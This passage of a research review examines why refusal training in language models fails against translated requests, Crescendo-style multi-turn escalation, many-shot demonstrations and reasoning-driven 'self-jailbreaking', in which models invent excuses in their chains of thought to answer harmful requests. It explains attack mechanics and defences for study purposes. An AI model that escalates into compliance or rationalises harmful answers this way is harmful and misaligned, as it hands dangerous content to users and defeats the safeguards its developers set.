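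The main restriction was that the model could use only material in the user's own text, without adding prohibited content or refining dangerous details. It could not fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful activities. A link or title did not count as the user's text. The exception covered only restricted or sensitive information, so it did not override other prohibitions or permit a harmful action described as a translation.

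Two requests presented as classification may look alike even if only one requires the model to write harmful content. If a moderator supplies a threatening message and asks for its category, the threat is already in the input. If the task requires the model to write the threatening message itself, the output contains new harmful content, whatever the task is called. Refusal training therefore has to teach the model to compare what it would produce with what it was given, as well as to recognize a list of suspicious tasks.

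Some cases fall between the two. A translation gives new information to someone who cannot read the original, even if the translator adds nothing. OpenAI's point about other tools is a reasonable reply, since Pernisi and colleagues used the commercial service DeepL to translate their harmful questions and answers into Italian. Summaries are a harder case because the model chooses what to include, and a good summary of a long, disorganised document could make its dangerous parts easier to use. When a model reads a web page or shared file, the user may never have seen the text, which weakens the argument that the user already had it.

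On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. That judgement covers the document as a whole and does not establish that the transformation rule kept its 2025 wording.

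*SpecEval* (2025) also reports significant gaps between developers' published specifications and what their models do. A test of disguised tasks should therefore check both whether a model produces new harmful content when the request is presented as a routine task and whether it refuses to transform text that the rules allow. Fu and colleagues measured refusal of harmless documents but had no category for harmful documents that a model should process.

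### Coverage of other languages

Changing a request's language is a cleaner test of refusal training's coverage than changing its task, because translation can keep the meaning nearly the same. If refusal training has taught a model to recognise harm in general, translating a harmful request should make little difference to whether the model refuses it.

*LASA* (2026) reports tests of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in ten languages, where the language of the prompt made a large difference. The attack success rate was 11% in English, but it ranged from 10% to 65% across the languages and averaged 28.4%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 9.7% and the English rate to zero, but in one language the rate fell only from 58% to 45%.

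The amount of text in each language does not fully explain the pattern. The original model's rate was 12% in Javanese, almost the same as in English, although Javanese presumably made up a very small part of its training data. Rates in some more widely written languages were much higher. A model can also have a low rate because it barely understands the requests, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo result showed, rather than because it has learned to refuse them.

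An earlier paper, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), reports that two multilingual safety training methods reduced harmful outputs by about 57% and 55% relative to the base model on a translated set of requests. Judges also preferred the trained models' answers to open-ended questions. But the base model remained better at translation, which the paper attributes to a lack of translation examples in the new training data. Developers who add safety data in many languages may therefore also need to add ordinary tasks to avoid making the model less useful.

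*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) extends this work to 44 languages for training and 60 for testing. To produce so much data, the researchers used templates that separate the framing of a question from the harmful thing it mentions, then translated and recombined the parts. They also included harmless requests and versions adapted to local cultures.

Training on this data improved safety even in languages the data did not include. This is encouraging because developers could hardly collect refusals in every language. It also suggests that models can learn something about harm that is not tied to particular words, which fits the transfer between tasks that Fu and colleagues found.

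The same work also found that safety differed between English and other languages, but which was safer depended on the model, contrary to the usual assumption that English is safer. The culturally adapted requests also exposed failures that direct translations missed. A local slur or a fraud that depends on one country's institutions may have no close English counterpart, so translating an English test set would leave it out.

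Pernisi and colleagues studied language and demonstrations together by testing six small open models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, on 418 harmful questions with compliant answers, all in Italian. On average, the models gave unsafe replies 68% of the time with one demonstration and 84% with 32. The negative log-likelihood of the harmful answers also fell as demonstrations were added, by progressively smaller amounts, much as one would expect from the power law in the English experiments.

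The study had no English comparison, so the high starting rate may not reflect poor safety training in Italian. Small open models might have done just as badly in English with the same questions. Pernisi and colleagues noticed that the two Qwen models, which Alibaba designed to be multilingual, gave fewer unsafe replies than the others, and suggested that this design might protect them. That is plausible, though the Qwen models also differed from the others in their training data and methods. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to test the same models on matched questions in both languages.

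Every prompt was in Italian, whether it contained one demonstration or 32. Weak coverage of Italian could therefore help to explain why the models were so unsafe with just one demonstration, but not why adding more raised the figure from 68% to 84%.

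## The view that gradual build-up is the weakness, in conversations and in reasoning

Covering more tasks and languages in refusal training does not obviously help against step-by-step escalation, in which no single request looks harmful. If refusal training teaches a model to judge requests one at a time, the model may never receive a request it has learned to refuse.

The same worry applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each sentence of the reasoning becomes context for the next, so a model could reach a harmful answer in small steps without any pressure from the user. Developers have mostly hoped that reasoning would instead help a model detect harm before it replies. Experiments have found both effects, and which one occurs seems to depend mostly on the model's training.

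### Messages that look harmless one at a time

*Great, Now Write an Article About That*, a 2024 paper by the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, drew attention to escalation by introducing an attack called Crescendo. In a blog post that April, Microsoft explained why the attack was hard to detect. Standard filters looked for harmful intent in each prompt, but no single prompt was a threat. There were also few warning signs for the model, because each request followed naturally from the model's previous reply and asked for only slightly more.

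Microsoft then gave the same filters the earlier conversation as well as the latest message, and the attack became much less effective. Apparently the filters could already detect the harm but had been given too little text. When the latest message refers back to an earlier reply, most of its meaning may lie in that reply, which a filter checking only the latest message never receives.

This explains why the filters failed, but the model itself reads the whole conversation. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle images as well as text, suggests several reasons why a model might fail too. Safety training may have less influence as a conversation gets longer, splitting up a harmful request may leave each part looking innocent, or detailed, cooperative replies early on may set a pattern that the model continues. If the last explanation is right, escalation is closely related to the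 many-shot attack, with the model's own replies serving as demonstrations.

### More chances to fail, or a growing tendency to fail

Long conversations would contain more failures even if nothing built up. If each reply independently had a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over ten replies and 64% over fifty. Evidence of build-up therefore has to show that the failure rate per reply rises.

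In *TAF-MED* (2026), the rate of unsafe replies rose over the conversation, though not steadily. The tests covered 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe medical guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one.

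71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. If failures at the three turns had been independent, the figure would have been about 87%, so failures tended to cluster in the same conversations. This could happen because earlier turns affect later ones, or because some questions are much harder to answer safely than others. Safety also depends on what the user says at each turn, and the improvement at the third turn counts against the simplest version of the build-up view, in which every extra turn makes a model less safe.

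In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models in conversations of up to 51 replies. They used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the model under test played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they generated every path through a tree with two continuations at each step. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

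| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

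Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B lost 44 percentage points over the first six replies and only 18 more over the next 45. Testing only the first reply would have missed the decline, but a few turns would have been enough to detect most of it.

The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the model's replies became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests cannot explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis caution that a mild message can still pursue a harmful aim indirectly. The number of turns, repeated requests and earlier replies also increased together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The surrounding conversation may have influenced the classifier's labels too. Because the study used only two requests, it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

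### How earlier turns change what the model represents

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for a cause in the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token. They studied five successful Crescendo conversations, using two versions of Llama 3 8B. One was Meta's standard assistant. The other had circuit breakers, a defence that changes how the model represents harmful text. Circuit-breaker training minimises

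max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the original model's representation of a piece of harmful text and h′ is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the new representation away from the one that had let the original model continue the harmful text. A second term keeps representations of ordinary text roughly as they were.

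The researchers first trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts from the representation of one token whether it came from a harmful or a harmless exchange. They trained it on 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind. On tokens held back from training, its accuracy was 99.7% for the standard model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers.

They then kept the wording of each conversation's harmful final reply fixed and varied only how many of the preceding turns the model read first. As they included more of the conversation, the probe generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually caused a sharp drop. When they replaced the history with a blunt request for the same material, the probe again classified more of the tokens as harmful.

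The reply was identical in every condition, so the difference came from its context. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each innocent-looking request keeps the model's representations in a region associated with harmless text, so nothing triggers a refusal. By the final turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful answer, and the model still represents that answer as harmless.

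Microsoft's blog post described Crescendo as exploiting a model's own responses, but the experiments only partly support this. The researchers blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies. In some conversations this made the final reply register as more harmful, but in others it changed little, probably because the user's messages had more influence. The researchers also presented the entire history as one user message, so that the model no longer appeared to have written any of it, and this made almost no difference. This result is evidence against the idea that models keep complying to stay consistent with their own past decisions. It also agrees with the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that role labels have less influence than they should.

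All five conversations in the study were successful attacks, so they cannot show whether representations also shift when the model eventually refuses. The probe was trained on single exchanges and, as the researchers acknowledge, might respond to some other difference between those and long conversations. A useful check would be to put unrelated small talk before the same harmful reply. If that lowered the harmful share just as much, the cause would be the presence of earlier text rather than a gradual approach to the subject.

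Protection against single prompts did not carry over well to multi-turn attacks. An automated version of the attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the model with circuit breakers, whereas the defence's developers had reported an average of 3.8% for single-turn attacks. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the automated attacker had up to ten turns and could retract failed messages. The model that judged success also sometimes disagreed with the researchers.

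### The case that reasoning protects

A reasoning model could use its chain of thought to examine a request before answering. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many safety failures to the way earlier models were trained. They had to respond at once, without time to think through difficult cases, and had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples because they were never given the rules to read.

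Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules. Developers begin with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They give a model a prompt and the relevant safety rules, and have it write a chain of thought that refers to those rules, followed by an answer. A reward model given the rules filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the reasoning model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall and apply the rules without having them in the prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the rules.

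OpenAI used this method for o1, its first full reasoning model. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, standard set | 99% | 100% |
| Safe replies, difficult set | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe replies, toxic conversations from a public collection | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests answered, although they look harmful | 92.4% | 94% |
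| Safe replies, text with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered, text with images | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model that had simply become more cautious would have refused more of them. With images, o1 refused far fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe replies. The two models differ in much more than their reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

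In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by varying how much o1-preview and o1-mini did. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks. In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while ignoring a marked passage, which the researchers filled with many examples of wrong answers. Adding examples made the attack more successful, as in earlier many-shot work. But for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose first, apparently because a model needed some reasoning to work out the pattern in the examples.

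Results were less encouraging when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker rewrote harmful requests and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. The researchers attribute this mostly to ambiguity. When rewriting removes any sign of bad purpose from a request for information with both good and bad uses, the rules may allow the model to answer. A judge comparing the answer with the original request may still mark it as harmful.

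Forty human testers also tried to break o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average did not rise steadily, since it was about 16 at all three levels in between. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies laws that others have written. More reasoning time can help the model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't fix a bad rule.

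*STAIR* reports similar benefits from training an open Llama model on safety reasoning, using preferences between individual steps. The model scored 0.88 for safe behaviour on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, 0.15 above the best alternative method.

Wang, Qin and colleagues argue in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that models given ordinary refusal training know enough to respond safely to unfamiliar attacks but don't use that knowledge reliably. When they sampled several replies to such an attack and kept the best, safety improved greatly as the number of samples grew. The inference is reasonable, but keeping the best of several replies can make a weak tendency look strong. A model that refuses only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of refusing at least once in ten tries.

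### Reasoning that leads to compliance

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports that reasoning could also make models less safe. The study covered open models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code without adding safety data. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and included DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, an Nvidia Nemotron model and the s1.1 series, which learned to reason from only 1,000 examples.

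The researchers gave each model 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with no attempt to trick it. GPT-5 scored the harmfulness of the final answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a failure. The reasoning models failed 60 to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. Some of these failures were mild, since a score of 2 could mean a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail.

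In many chains of thought, the model first described the request as harmful and then found an excuse to answer it, such as assuming that the user was a researcher or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the request indicated either. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It occurred in roughly 20 to 60% of the failures, depending on the model.

When the researchers asked the models to classify the same requests, they labelled 95 to 99% of them unsafe. This suggests that maths and code training had not erased the models' knowledge of harm. However, every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The chains of thought are better evidence, because in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases the model correctly reasoned that the request was harmful or illegal before it complied.

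To see what the excuses changed, the researchers identified two directions in the model's activations, one associated with compliance and one with perceived harmfulness. At each layer of the network, they measured

score = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖V‖,

where h is the activation, v is the direction at that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined length of the direction vectors at all layers. In 102 cases that they had checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. They then had the model rewrite each of these sentences until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning untouched. The rewritten sentences changed the scores by only −0.2 and 0.1.

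Pushing the model's activations back towards perceived harmfulness right after an excuse restored many refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations, where a harmful reply registered as less harmful after an innocuous build-up, but in self-jailbreaking the model writes the build-up itself.

But the reasoning was only part of the cause. At the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written any reasoning, its compliance score was already much higher than the original Qwen model's. The maths and science training had made the model more inclined to comply from the start, and the excuses in its reasoning then added to that tendency.

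A small amount of safety data largely solved the problem for direct requests. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules added to its usual 1,000 training examples. Its failure rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on science and mathematics tests. A Llama model's failure rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. But on a much more varied collection of jailbreaks, the two retrained models still failed 19.7% and 24.6% of the time. Using the full set of about 1,000 safety examples left the Llama model's failure rate at a similar level, 21.4%, so adding examples of attacks would probably have helped more than adding plain harmful requests.

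Excuses also still appeared in about 37% of the retrained s1.1-7B's safe responses. The model had become less compliant overall and usually refused anyway. Monitoring its chain of thought for excuses would therefore flag many safe responses.

### Training data, reasoning length and the whole conversation

Longer reasoning does not always protect a model. It helped o1 apply clear rules, but Yong and Bach cite a study in which preventing reasoning models from thinking made them substantially safer. Both results could hold if the models had learned to use their reasoning differently. OpenAI trained o1 to recall and apply safety rules. Training on maths problems presumably rewards finding some way to an answer, and it includes few cases where the right response is to decline.

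Training data therefore seems most likely to be the deciding factor, since adding 50 examples changed the outcome in otherwise similar models. Training on conversations also appears to help with escalation. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains models that handle images and text on dialogues of one to ten turns, and reports large improvements in safety over several turns with no loss of safety on single prompts. In one example, a small Qwen model answered a single question safely but drifted into unsafe advice when the same aim was spread over four turns. After the training, it kept refusing the harmful details and suggested safer alternatives. However, safety training may leave older behaviour in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

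None of these experiments varied both the training and the length of the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long their models reasoned but not how they were trained, while Yong and Bach varied the training but held reasoning at 500 tokens. To find out whether extra reasoning strengthens whatever a model has already learned to do, researchers could train one base model with and without safety reasoning, then test both versions at several reasoning lengths.

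Having the whole conversation in context is not enough either. The Llama models had the full history when they represented harmful replies as harmless, and that history caused the effect. Microsoft's filters did better with the same kind of information because they were designed to judge the conversation rather than continue it. A model could in principle use its chain of thought to assess where a series of requests is leading, but it may have to learn to do so. GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, and its safety on the medical request still fell from 90% to 28%. Salmani and Lewis kept its settings fixed, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would have slowed the decline.

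## Why examples change the answer: inference about the task or something like retraining

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that earlier turns in a conversation changed how a model represented a harmful reply, and many experiments show that demonstrations make such replies more probable. These results don't settle what a model does with the earlier text. One account is that the model infers what kind of text it is reading, perhaps a transcript of an assistant that complies with every request, and continues in the same way. A rival account is that the examples change the model's computation much as brief fine-tuning on them would, except that the change lasts only while they are in the prompt.

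The two accounts may describe the same process in different terms. But they lead researchers to measure different things, and they give different explanations of why enough examples override refusal training.

### A law for inferring the task

Arora and colleagues started from an idealised learner with a fixed list of tasks that a text might be following. Each task has a prior, its probability before any examples appear, and the learner can calculate how probable any example would be under each task. After each example, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of tasks that made the example likely and lower that of the others. The updated probability is called the posterior.

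For a many-shot attack, two hypotheses are enough: this assistant complies with harmful requests, or it refuses them. Let ρ be the prior of the complying hypothesis. Let p be the probability of a compliant answer under that hypothesis, and q its much smaller probability under the refusing one. After n demonstrations of compliance, the posterior of the complying hypothesis is

ρpⁿ / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ).

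The next answer is compliant with probability p under one hypothesis and q under the other. Weighting these by the two posteriors gives the Bayesian law:

P(compliant answer) = (ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ⁺¹) / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ).

The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, but real ones differ in how informative they are, and a model reads them token by token. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced n with Kn, where K is an efficiency coefficient that they fitted to the data.

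The law is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the probability of the complying hypothesis divided by that of the refusing one:

odds after n demonstrations = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (p/q)^(Kn).

Suppose each demonstration doubles the odds. A prior of one in a thousand then reaches even odds after about 10 demonstrations, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A prior of one in a million reaches even odds after about 20.

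| Demonstrations | Posterior, prior of one in a thousand | Posterior, prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 97% | 3% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 97% |

If the complying hypothesis starts out a thousand times less likely, the curve moves only ten demonstrations to the right and keeps the same shape. The shift is this small because it grows with the logarithm of that factor, and the theorem of Wei and colleagues contains the same logarithm.

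Training could protect a model better by changing p or q. If each demonstration raised the odds of the complying hypothesis by only 10%, it would take about 73 demonstrations to bring a prior of one in a thousand to even odds. If training lowered p, the model would give fewer harmful answers even with all its weight on the complying hypothesis. How well refusal training protects a model therefore depends on which of these quantities it changes.

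### What training changed in the tests

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small models trained from scratch, with about 8 million to 114 million parameters. The training data came from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that generate strings of symbols. Each process supplied an equal share of the data, so the researchers knew what the priors should be.

Models with one or two layers did not learn from examples. In the deeper models, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. The efficiency coefficient also tended to be higher for longer examples, which carry more information. So in this artificial setting, the quantities in the law seem to correspond to something real.

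The researchers then fine-tuned the models to favour one of the five processes. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning shifted the prior sharply towards that process but had little effect on the models' knowledge of the others. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior shifted. Direct preference optimisation changed the models' knowledge more, and lowered the probability of correct symbols even for the favoured process. As this training continued, all the formulas, including the Bayesian one, fitted the curves less well.

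In tests on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, the quality of the fit depended far more on the model than on the formula. The Bayesian law's error was about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 29% for the older Gemma 2B.

Arora and colleagues' most useful comparison for refusal training was between Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted priors for harmful requests and for undesirable personality traits. But the posteriors still rose with more examples until they levelled off near their maximum. The researchers concluded that tuning had made unsafe behaviour less likely at the outset but no harder to bring back through examples. They suggested that developers may use too little computation for tuning, compared with pretraining, to change what a model knows.

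The researchers did not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners, because formulas with no Bayesian content fitted about as well. The conclusion about priors should be treated with the same caution, because they estimated the priors by fitting the law to the curve and could not read them directly out of Llama. If the law is wrong, the fitted number may not measure any belief about the task. The raw curves support the weaker conclusion that the tuned model started out less likely to give unsafe answers, but enough examples still brought them back. That result also comes from only one pair of models.

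### Evidence that counts for less as it accumulates

In the worked example, the posterior jumps from 3% to 97% within ten demonstrations. Claude 2.0's compliance rose much more gradually and was still rising at 205 demonstrations. Averaging over requests with different priors would smooth the curve somewhat. Later examples may also add less evidence than earlier ones.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, built this slowdown into a model of how a language model's "belief" in a behaviour changes. Here belief just means the probability implied by the model's answers. Their formula is

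log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

The term b is the prior in log-odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. When α is zero, every example multiplies the odds by the same factor, as in the simpler law. The last term accounts for a different way of changing the model's behaviour, described below.

The discount comes from the power law for negative log-likelihood. If the negative log-likelihood of the nth example falls in proportion to n^(−α), the total over N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α). Suppose α is 0.5 and the examples multiply the odds by 2^√N. A prior of one in a thousand now reaches even odds after about 100 examples, and one in a million after about 400. Lowering the prior therefore protects more than the simple doubling rule suggests, though someone with a large context window could still overcome the lower prior.

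The am term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for answers that matched a trait and the average for answers that didn't. The strength of the steering is m, and a measures how much the model responds to it. If a single direction in the activations represents the trait, steering along it should add a constant to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, just as changing the prior would.

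They tested this formula with yes-or-no questions about five traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, using up to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the formula. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the answer matching the trait the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. Qwen and Gemma models of similar size gave comparable results, although Qwen's correlation for the number of examples needed was lower, at 0.91. Llama 3.1 70B also followed the formula, but switched to the answer matching the trait after only a few examples.

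These are good predictions from four fitted numbers, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers held out steering strengths, not longer prompts, so the correlations don't show that the formula can predict behaviour for prompts with more examples than those used to fit it. Personality questions also have one-word answers with a clear opposite, whereas a reply to a harmful request can be partly helpful, evasive or wrong. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues reported that it fitted these averages better than it fitted the raw data.

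Very strong steering broke the expected pattern and drove answers towards chance. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. These models may represent the trait in a way that a single direction doesn't capture, or the researchers may have found the wrong direction.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* looks for the two hypotheses inside a model. The researchers collected hidden states from Qwen3-VL-8B under prompts with different mixtures of examples, then tested how many bell-shaped clusters best described them. Two clusters scored better than one, three or four on a measure that penalises complexity. This fits the idea of a safe mode and a harmful mode, but contrasting prompts could have split the hidden states into two groups even in a model with no such modes.

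Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account more strictly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of its data carries no information. If such a learner gives an outcome a 30% chance, the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation must also average 30%. Otherwise, it could predict how its forecast would change and should already have adjusted it. In experiments, the language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

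That result rules out the strict version of the account. It is weaker evidence against the looser claim that models behave roughly as if they were weighing two hypotheses, and Arora and colleagues needed only that claim. But Bigelow and colleagues' discount fits only the looser version, because an ideal learner would not give its hundredth independent example less weight than its first. The discount therefore describes how real models depart from the ideal but doesn't explain why.

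### Context as a change of weights

The retraining account starts from an algebraic result about transformers, the standard design for language models. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. Earlier text can affect the current token only through attention, which changes the input to the feed-forward network. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing that network's weights could have exactly the same effect as the earlier text.

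Take a network with a single weight of 3. Without the earlier text its input is 2, and with that text its input is 4, so its output rises from 6 to 12. Someone could get the same output by deleting the earlier text and changing the weight from 3 to 6. For a full matrix of weights W, the smallest change that does this is

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²,

where A(x) is the output of attention for the current token alone and A(C, x) is its output with the context C. The change is of rank one, which makes it a very simple kind of adjustment to a large matrix. The model never carries it out. Its stored weights stay the same, and the changed weights are only another way to describe the result.

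The theorem is exact, but it holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and even for an untrained network with random weights. It therefore doesn't show by itself that a model is learning anything. Dherin and colleagues also wrote the sequence of changes as gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts weights in the direction that most reduces error. But they pointed out that anyone can write any series of additions this way by choosing a suitable measure of error. The interesting question is whether the changes resemble those that training on the examples would make.

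They checked this in transformers trained on linear regression, where each example is a pair of numbers or vectors related by a simple rule. Reading more examples reduced the error in a similar way to fine-tuning on them, and the weight changes implied by the examples pointed in a similar direction to those made by fine-tuning. Each further example also changed the implied weights by less, which is at least consistent with the slowdown Bigelow and colleagues modelled. But the implied change is different for every token the model processes, whereas fine-tuning makes one change that applies to all of them.

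Regression tasks are very different from conversation. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the algebra to more realistic transformer blocks but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) had already given reasons for doubt in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. They compared prompting with fine-tuning in LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model trained on ordinary text, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. They also objected that some of the theoretical work relied on hand-built weights. One construction required more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices to be zero, while real models have far fewer zeros.

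### The derivation for many-shot attacks

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* applies this account to harmful demonstrations. The derivation supposes that reading N demonstrations has the same effect as taking one small step of gradient descent on them. Let Z(x; θ) be the model's activation for a harmful request x when its weights are θ, and let gᵢ be the gradient for demonstration i, so that training would move the weights in the direction −gᵢ. With a step size of η, the activation after the step is

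Z(x; θ − (η/N) Σ gᵢ) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N) Σ J gᵢ,

where J describes how the activation responds to small changes in the weights. This is a first-order approximation. It replaces a curve with its tangent, so it is accurate only when the step is small. On this view, each demonstration nudges the request's activation in the direction in which fine-tuning on that demonstration would have nudged it.

The derivation is weak because it assumes the link between prompting and fine-tuning, defining the activation after reading the demonstrations as the activation after a gradient step. The rest of the argument would be true of any small training step. The theorem of Dherin and colleagues does not justify the assumption, because it guarantees that some equivalent change of weights exists, but not that this change resembles training on harmful answers.

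The formula also doesn't explain why more demonstrations have a stronger effect. It divides the sum of the gradients by N, so if the demonstrations are similar, 100 of them produce about the same shift as 10. The effect grows only if η grows with N, and the derivation gives no reason for that. A small step is also an odd way to explain a change from refusing a request to answering it. The paper calls the prompted model "structurally isomorphic" to a fine-tuned one, but its limitations section describes the theory as an approximation that leaves out details of architecture, text generation and safety training.

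### The drift of a harmful request

The same paper includes a measurement that doesn't depend on the derivation. The researchers placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct at the request's last token. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They fitted two such directions to other harmful and harmless prompts, which formed distinct regions on the resulting map.

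After one demonstration, the request's activations lay mostly in the harmful region, and the models refused. Each increase in the number of demonstrations moved the activations further towards the harmless region. By 16 demonstrations, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side.

The researchers interpret this as each demonstration shifting the activations by a small, steady amount. Their measurements can't easily establish that, because the number of demonstrations doubled at each step. If the clusters were evenly spaced, the activations would move by a fixed amount per doubling, so later demonstrations would have much less effect than early ones. A two-dimensional plot also omits any changes in the thousands of other dimensions.

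The experiment would be more informative with harmless question-and-answer pairs in place of the harmful ones. If those moved the request just as far, the drift would reflect a longer prompt or a repeated layout, and would be little evidence of harmful learning. Still, the result resembles the shift that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in escalating conversations. Together, the two findings make it likely that both kinds of attack interfere with how a model recognises harm, whatever the process.

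### Where the accounts agree and where they could come apart

Drift fits the inference account as well as the retraining account. A model that was changing its estimate of which assistant it was imitating would have to store the new estimate somewhere, most likely in its activations. Bigelow and colleagues' steering results support this reading, since pushing the activations in one direction had the same effect on answers as changing a prior. Dherin and colleagues found that the effect of context in realistic transformer blocks has two parts, a simple change of weights and an added vector much like the ones used for steering. Both accounts may be right if the model infers which assistant to imitate and does so through changes that resemble retraining.

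Both accounts also explain why refusal training might delay an attack without stopping it. In the inference account, training lowers the prior probability that the task calls for compliance, so the model needs more evidence before it complies. In the retraining account, training starts the model further from compliance, so it takes more demonstrations to get there. Under either account, a few examples of refusal should make the model more likely to refuse, and the many-shot paper proposes a defence based on this.

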